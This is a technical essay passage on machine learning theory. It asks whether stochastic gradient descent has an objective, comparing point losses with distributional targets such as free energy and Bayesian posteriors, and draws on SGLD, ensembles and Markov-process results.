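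A trained network can carry out Bayesian inference even if its training did not. Developers train a prior-data fitted network on many artificial datasets so that, given a new dataset, it directly outputs approximate posterior predictions. Such a network averages over hypotheses about the new data but not over its own weights. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) finds that ensembles of independently trained networks predict better than their average member at every size tested. Within the range of dataset sizes used in training, the gain in log predictive density was 1.7 to 3.1 percent.

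### Five procedures compared

The four conditions give different verdicts on five procedures:

| Procedure | Output | Response | Representation | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | In the limit of small steps and long runs | In the same limit | In saved samples | If someone averages the samples |
| Tuned constant-rate SGD | Near a minimum, under strong assumptions | Only with retuning | In saved samples | If someone averages the samples |
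| SGD with a decaying rate | At best the peak of a valley | The peak moves correctly, the spread does not | Only in special cases | No |
| Ensemble of runs | Roughly, in some experiments | Unreliable | In disagreement between members | Yes |
| Guessing until the data fit | Exact | Exact | In a collection of guesses | If someone averages the guesses |

SGLD's update includes an explicit prior, and the number of examples sets the noise it injects, so SGLD adjusts to new data without retuning. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* accepts that SGLD samples the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs.

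In tuned constant-rate SGD, the prior enters through the loss as weight decay. If the gradient noise is equal in all directions, the prior can be strengthened without retuning, because the extra weight decay raises the curvature and narrows both the posterior and the distribution of SGD iterates by the same factor. If the noise is uneven, SGD also requires a preconditioner matched to the measured noise.

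SGD with a decaying learning rate converges to an optimum instead of sampling around one, so any remaining variation between runs comes from their starting points and the valleys of the loss they reach. In a linear model without weight decay, this variation can exactly match the posterior's, but no general result guarantees this match in a deep network.

**An ensemble of runs** represents uncertainty and averages over it, but its members may not follow the posterior distribution. For example, Peleg and Hein changed the scale of the initial weights, which altered SGD's results but not the posterior over functions. Sommer and Rügamer accordingly call ensembles a valid posterior approximation only in special cases.

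*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles average exactly over a posterior. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best choice puts all its mass on the best-fitting parameters. These parameters all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and averaging over it is exact. This prior depends on the data, so it does not meet the usual condition that the prior is chosen before the data are seen. The argument also does not determine how much weight each best-fitting network should have.

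**Guessing networks from the prior until one fits the data** gives an exact posterior sample for a likelihood that is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. Changing the prior or the data changes the distribution of accepted networks exactly according to Bayes' rule. The procedure uses no gradients, and a failed guess doesn't improve the next one. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the guessed networks were also less accurate than networks trained with normally initialized SGD.

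## Whether a distribution can be the objective of training

Training can have an objective without being Bayesian inference. For example, full-batch gradient descent on a loss with a single minimum minimizes that loss without sampling from a distribution. The objective of SGD with persistent noise is harder to describe, because the parameters keep moving after the loss has levelled off. One can conclude either that such training has no objective or that its objective is a distribution.

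### Two arguments

The dissolution argument rejects the question:

1. An objective of training is a function of the parameters that training drives to its optimum.
2. SGD drives no function of the parameters to its optimum. It settles into a distribution.
3. The question of what SGD's objective is therefore rests on a false assumption.

The replacement argument gives the question a new answer:

1. SGD lowers the distributional free energy.
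2. Whatever a process systematically lowers is its objective.
3. SGD's objective is therefore a distributional target, and the loss is only one term in it.

### Weights that keep moving

There is good evidence that SGD does not settle at a point in large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet101, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. The standard schedule starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 epochs. At each rate the loss levelled off, but the full gradient, which is zero at a minimum, stayed about the same size. In a 300-epoch run at a constant rate of 0.01, the loss made no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and the gradient again did not shrink. A small transformer trained on text behaved similarly. In an experiment on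 CIFAR-10, however, the gradient did go to zero.

Zhang and colleagues propose defining convergence by the distribution of the weights rather than the weights themselves. They prove that the change in the time-averaged loss vanishes. The theorem does not specify the value of that loss, so it does not identify anything that training optimizes.

Weights can also keep moving without gradient noise. In a synthetic test by the same researchers, exact gradient descent on the function $100\sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$ converged to a point at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.04 it overshot and spent the last 500 of 2,000 steps jumping among a few points where the gradient is not zero. A distribution concentrated on a few such points is not a Gibbs distribution of the loss at any positive temperature. Settling into a distribution is therefore weak evidence that training trades loss against entropy.

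### When a point target returns

In other training runs, the target is a single point. A run converges to a minimum if the learning rate decays suitably, or if the rate is small and the network can fit every example perfectly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues compare the abrupt drop in temperature at a perfect fit to superconductivity, in which a material suddenly loses electrical resistance when cooled.

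The dissolution argument makes the existence of an objective depend oddly on the dataset. In the toy problem on a sphere, SGD converges with two training examples but fluctuates forever with three, even though the update rule and the form of the loss are the same. The argument therefore implies that SGD has an objective with two examples and loses it when a third is added. A defender could accept this, but it is simpler to say that SGD minimizes the loss in both cases and that noise keeps it from converging in the second.

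The argument's first premise is also too strict. Taken literally, it implies that gradient descent has no objective if it gets stuck in a local minimum or if an engineer stops it early. The essay *The ground of optimization* sets a looser standard. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations into a small set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed on the way. One of its examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. The program still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running.

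SGD in a quadratic valley meets this standard. In the earlier example with two directions, uniform noise and a learning rate of 0.02, moving the parameters a distance of 1 from the minimum in the flat direction displaces them by about 32 standard deviations. On average, this displacement shrinks to one standard deviation within about 170 steps. The parameters return to a small region instead of a point, which the definition allows.

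### A modified loss

One can also reject the dissolution argument by finding some other function of the parameters that SGD does minimize. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a candidate that they call the entropic loss. They look for a function on which many tiny steps have the same effect as one ordinary step on the original loss. To first order in the learning rate, and leaving out weight decay, the average over minibatches is

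$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}|\hat g|^2 = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}\,C(\theta).$$

The $|\nabla L|^2$ term corrects for finite steps and also applies to full-batch training. The last term penalizes regions with noisy gradients.

The two-parameter network $uwx$ shows what the noise term adds. Along the curve $uw = 1$, the penalty is proportional to $u^2 + w^2$, which is 2 at $u = w = 1$ and 4.25 at $u = 2$, $w = 0.5$. The entropic loss is therefore lowest where the two weights have equal size, and the exact calculation for this network showed that SGD ends up there. So for motion along the curve, SGD has a point target, even though the stated loss is constant along the curve.

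However, the entropic loss does not account for the spread of the parameters, because averaging over minibatches keeps the drift and discards the fluctuations. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is the same at all parameter values, $\mathrm{Tr}\,C$ is constant and the entropic loss has the same minimum as the original loss, but SGD still fluctuates around that minimum.

As evidence for their theory, Ziyin and colleagues trained the image-recognition network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the gradients grew after they cut the learning rate at 100 epochs. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain this, since a lower rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. Zhang and colleagues likewise found larger gradients at smaller constant rates. In a fixed quadratic valley with uniform noise, gradients should shrink instead, because the mean squared gradient is $T$ times the sum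 of the curvatures. But stability could also explain the larger gradients. Gradient descent cannot stay where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so lowering the rate allows it to enter sharper regions, where gradients are larger. Zhang and colleagues did observe greater sharpness at smaller rates.

### Sampling as optimization over distributions

The dissolution argument depends on the assumption that only functions of the parameters can be objectives. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) gives a reason to drop this assumption. One can sample from a target distribution by minimizing, over distributions, any quantity whose minimum lies at the target, such as the KL divergence to the target.

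It is natural to describe the posterior as SGLD's objective. Welling and Teh specified the posterior first and then designed an update to reach it. If the steps are too large, SGLD settles into a distribution that measurably differs from the posterior, and its users can call the difference an error. It would be strange to say that SGLD has no objective just because its target is a distribution rather than a parameter setting.

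If a function of distributions can be an objective, the dissolution argument fails. The replacement argument still requires showing that SGD lowers the free energy and that systematically lowering a quantity makes it an objective.

### Which free energy SGD lowers

SGD in its continuous-time limit lowers the free energy that contains the loss if the noise is uniform. When the noise is uneven, Chaudhari and Soatto prove this only for a free energy in which the implicit potential $\Phi$ takes the place of the loss. The replacement argument must use the same free energy in its first premise and its conclusion, so if it uses the one with $\Phi$, it does not show that the loss is one term of the objective.

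If the free energy uses the loss, the first premise is false for uneven noise. This free energy has its only minimum at the Gibbs distribution of the loss. If many runs start in that distribution, SGD with uneven noise generally moves them out of it, so the free energy must rise. In the example with curvatures 1 and 10 and $C = A$, the variances start at $T$ and $0.1\,T$, where $T = \eta/(2B)$, and SGD widens the second to $T$. The average loss rises by $4.5\,T$ and the entropy term, which is subtracted from it, rises by $1.15\,T$, so the free energy rises by about $3.35\,T$.

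### Ink in water

The premise that a process's objective is whatever it systematically lowers has a more general problem. *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Merhav, 2010) reviews a theorem about Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If such a process has a stationary distribution, the KL divergence from its current distribution over states to the stationary one never rises.

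The proof is short. Start the same process from two different distributions, and let $P_t$ and $P'_t$ be the results after $t$ steps. Now compare the joint distributions of the current and the next state. Both use the same transition probabilities, so the divergence between them is just $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P'_t)$. Ignoring the current state cannot increase a divergence, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{t+1}\,\|\,P'_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P'_t).$$

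If $P'$ starts as the stationary distribution, it does not change, which proves the theorem. The proof does not require detailed balance, so it also covers processes with a circulating current.

When the stationary distribution is uniform over $K$ states, the divergence is $\log K$ minus the entropy, so it falls as the entropy rises. A drop of ink spreading through a glass of water is an example. The replacement argument's second premise implies that the ink has the objective of spreading evenly, which most people would take as a sign that the premise is wrong.

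The premise also gives every process too many objectives. Merhav shows that for any convex function $Q$, the quantity

$$\sum_x P(x)\,Q\!\left(\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)}\right)$$

never rises either, where $P$ is the stationary distribution. The KL divergence with its arguments swapped is one example. *General H-theorem and entropies that violate the second law* (2012) calls these quantities universal Lyapunov functions, because they never rise in any Markov process.

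### Steepest descent as a stricter requirement

One could require the process to lower its objective as steeply as possible, not merely to lower it. Crucinio (2025), in *A note on the unique properties of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for sampling*, gives a reason why this favours the KL divergence. A sampler has no access to the normalizing constant $Z$, so its direction of steepest descent must stay the same when the target $\pi$ is multiplied by a constant $c$. Multiplying $\pi$ by $c$ adds $c - 1 - \log c$ to a version of the KL divergence that allows unnormalized targets. This does not depend on the sampler's current distribution $\mu$, so the direction stays the same. For half the integrated squared difference between $\mu$ and $\pi$, the multiplication adds a term $-(c-1)\int\mu\pi$, which depends on $\mu$, so the direction changes.

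Crucinio proves that the KL divergence and its constant multiples are the only Bregman divergences with this invariance. An earlier theorem establishes the same for the family that Merhav discusses. These results are a good but not conclusive reason to single out the KL divergence, because the kernel Stein discrepancy, which belongs to neither family, does not depend on $Z$ either.

*From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows* (2023) explains that the path of steepest descent also depends on how distance between distributions is measured. Under the Fisher–Rao metric, steepest descent on the KL divergence reweights probability in place, without moving it through parameter space. Suppose that one valley holds ten times as much of the target's mass as another, and that half the runs start in each, already at equilibrium within it. By Crucinio's formula, the odds of a run being in the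 larger valley rise from 1 to 1 to 4.3 to 1 after one unit of time. Under the Wasserstein distance, which describes noisy gradient descent, the odds barely change until runs start to cross the ridge between the valleys.

Ink diffusing through water follows steepest descent on negative entropy under the Wasserstein distance, so requiring steepest descent does not exclude it. *The ground of optimization* does exclude it, by requiring that the target configurations be a much smaller set than the starting ones. Almost every arrangement of ink and water is well mixed, so the two sets are nearly the same size. The essay uses the same reasoning to deny that the universe is an optimizing system as it drifts toward maximum entropy. SGD at a low temperature meets the requirement because it settles into a tiny part of parameter space. The runs at very high learning rates, in which Sadrtdinov and colleagues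 found the weights wandering almost at random over a sphere, would not meet it.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The best reply to the triviality objection is to claim less. With uniform noise, we can write down the loss and calculate the temperature before training starts. The free energy then gives falsifiable predictions about the effect of changing the loss or the temperature. Doubling the batch size should halve every variance in a quadratic valley. Adding a penalty $R(\theta)$ to the loss, without changing the noise, should multiply the stationary density by $e^{-R/T}$, up to normalization.

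The description is much less informative if we define the potential from the outcome, as with $\Phi$, because the corresponding free energy then cannot rise, whatever the process does.

Between these extremes, one could measure $\Phi$ at one temperature and use it to predict the distribution at another. This works for a quadratic loss with constant noise, even if the noise differs across directions. It fails in the earlier example of two wells, where $\Phi$ changes with the temperature. There, using the $\Phi$ measured at $T = 0.1$ to predict the distribution at $T = 0.01$ overestimates the ratio between the densities at the bottoms of the two wells by a factor of about 260,000.

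For uneven noise, it is better to calculate the potential from the loss and the noise without looking at the outcome. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* does this in the limit of small learning rates. We can then predict how changing the loss or the noise would alter the time SGD spends near each minimum.

The experiments in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* fall short of this standard. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted the temperature instead of predicting it, and they say their main limitation is that they focused only on the learning rate. They could also have doubled the learning rate and the batch size together. If the temperature depends only on their ratio, the loss and entropy should stay about the same. This would test the rule for the temperature but not whether the distribution has the Gibbs form, because in the continuous-time model the stationary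 distribution depends only on the ratio even when the noise is uneven.

Being useful for prediction is still not enough to make something an objective. Merhav uses the example of a queue where customers arrive at rate $\lambda$ and a single server can handle them at a higher rate $\mu$. The probability of finding $x$ customers is proportional to $(\lambda/\mu)^x$, which is a Gibbs distribution with queue length as the loss and a temperature of $1/\log(\mu/\lambda)$. If one customer arrives per minute and the server can handle two, the queue is empty half the time. If arrivals rise to 1.5 per minute, the free energy correctly predicts that it will be empty a quarter of the time. The queue also shortens again after a sudden crowd. Yet few people would say that the queue itself has the objective of being short.

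*The ground of optimization* describes a further property, retargetability, which SGD has and the queue lacks. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing the queue's arrival rate affects only how strongly short lengths dominate, but swapping two labels in a training program sends the same network toward a different function. Engineers can rewrite the loss term of the free energy almost at will, whereas the learning rate and batch size control only the weight of the entropy term when the noise is uniform. This is a good reason to keep calling the loss an objective even where the free energy better predicts the result.

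### An engineer raises only the batch size

Suppose an engineer doubles the batch size to make better use of new hardware and changes nothing else. The dissolution argument implies that training had no objective before or after the change. On the usual view, the objective is still the loss, and SGD now comes closer to minimizing it. The replacement argument implies that the engineer has changed the objective, because doubling the batch size halves the temperature and therefore the weight of the entropy term.

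The effect can be large. In the earlier example of a narrow basin and a wide one, halving the temperature from 0.005 to 0.0025 reduces the wide basin's share of runs at equilibrium from 65 percent to 3 percent, so the loss alone does not determine the shares.

Changing the batch size changes the temperature, a coefficient that weighs one term of the free energy against another, much as the strength of weight decay does in a penalized loss. Most engineers would agree that changing the weight decay changes what they are minimizing. But they choose weight decay for its effect on the solution, whereas this engineer chose the batch size for efficiency. Whether the objective has changed therefore depends on whether it is defined as what the engineer intends or as what the process lowers, since only the latter has changed.

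Chaudhari and Soatto recommend raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size to preserve the entropy term. That advice assumes the temperature matters to the engineer. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* treats only the learning rate as temperature, so the batch size affects the energies instead, through the noise variance. For uniform noise, both conventions give the same distribution because it depends only on the ratio of energy to temperature, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two the engineer "really" changed.

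### Two losses with one stationary distribution

Now consider two training problems with the same learning rate and batch size, and again let $T = \eta/(2B)$. One has an elongated loss and uneven noise, and the other has a round loss and uniform noise:

| | Elongated loss | Round loss |
|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 1 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Noise variances | 1 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Stationary variances | $T$ and $T$ | $T$ and $T$ |
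| Stationary variances with an added penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lvert\theta\rvert^2$ | $0.5\,T$ and $0.91\,T$ | $0.5\,T$ and $0.5\,T$ |

Without the penalty, the two processes have the same stationary distribution and implicit potential, so they have the same objective if the objective is the free energy that contains $\Phi$.

However, the processes respond differently to the same penalty. Adding it to $\Phi$ gives a predicted variance of $0.5\,T$ in both directions, which is correct for the round loss but wrong for the elongated one. Even without the penalty, a displacement in the second direction decays ten times as fast under the elongated loss as under the round one.

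An objective should help predict what a process will do when someone changes its instructions or disturbs it. The stationary distribution is not enough for this, because it does not determine the loss and the noise separately. The case therefore counts against identifying SGD's objective with $\Phi$, but it does not affect the claim about uniform noise, where the loss and temperature are known from the start.

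### A model trained only once

If a developer trains one large model, publishes the final parameters and never repeats the run, the result is a single parameter vector, which has no entropy. The target distribution therefore seems to describe runs that will never happen.

The distribution can still describe the chances of each result before the run starts, as probabilities do for a single coin toss. These chances can guide a decision even for a single run. In the two-basin example, the developer could double the batch size to make the wide basin unlikely. Once the developer fixes the random seed, the result is determined apart from small hardware variations, and the distribution expresses only ignorance of that result.

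If training has a long phase with persistent noise, the successive parameter settings of one run also form a distribution. The developer publishes only one setting, so when training stops can matter. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers whose accuracy was fairly stable while their predictions for individual images varied widely.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* assigns a related number to a single trained network by treating all the parameters near it as an ensemble. It adds the number of bits needed to specify that neighbourhood to the average number needed to encode the data with a network drawn from it. The sum has the same form as the quantity that Bayes' rule minimizes. For the language model Pythia 31M, the earlier probability estimate implies that specifying the neighbourhood takes about 1.2 billion bits, which may be far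 too high. If the network saves one bit per token (a word or word fragment) compared with a simpler model, the savings offset those bits after about 1.2 billion tokens.

This number describes the result but does not show that training was lowering the sum. The main difficulty with a distributional target also remains, which is that a single model can be judged by its loss but not by whether it matches a distribution. A run that ends in the less probable basin is not a failure, because a perfect sampler would sometimes end there too. A distributional target is therefore a standard for training procedures, and developers who care about a particular model need another standard as well.

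### Whose target it is

Researchers mean different things when they describe SGD by a target distribution. For Mandt and colleagues, the designer chooses a posterior as the target and then tunes SGD to match it.

Their method involves a minimization that is easy to confuse with the one in the replacement argument. Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of many runs at time $t$, $q$ their stationary distribution and $p$ the posterior. $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,q)$ falls on its own as training proceeds. The researchers minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ by choosing the settings. This second divergence stays fixed throughout a run, so SGD does not lower it, and it can remain large, as it did for plain SGD on the wine and protein data.

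Chaudhari and Soatto derive their potential from the stationary distribution of SGD, so they treat the target as a property of the training process. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* also derives its energies from the loss and the noise, not from anyone's intention. As the learning rate shrinks, SGD concentrates near the critical points with the lowest energy, so on this account the target again becomes a small set of parameter settings.

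If an "objective" must be a standard that training can fail to meet, a posterior chosen by the designer qualifies more clearly than SGD's own stationary distribution. SGD can settle into a distribution that differs from the chosen posterior, and the designer can measure the difference. The stationary distribution is by definition the one SGD settles into, although SGD may take too long to reach it.

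Sadrtdinov and colleagues come closest to using the target as a modelling device. They present the free energy as part of an analogy with thermodynamics and ask which range of learning rates the analogy holds for. Such a device can be useful for small networks and fail for large ones, and that failure would not imply that anyone was wrong about the objective. They sometimes use stronger wording, saying that SGD "implicitly minimizes" the free energy, but their experiments support the more modest use.

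In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, the optimizer lowers the training loss, and the architecture makes simple functions abundant in parameter space. The optimizer only has to sample low-loss parameters without much bias. The loss remains the objective, and the distribution describes which of the many low-loss solutions training is likely to find. This fits ordinary practice better than the replacement argument does. Engineers who let the learning rate decay to zero treat the remaining spread as an error to remove, while those who run SGLD want the spread.
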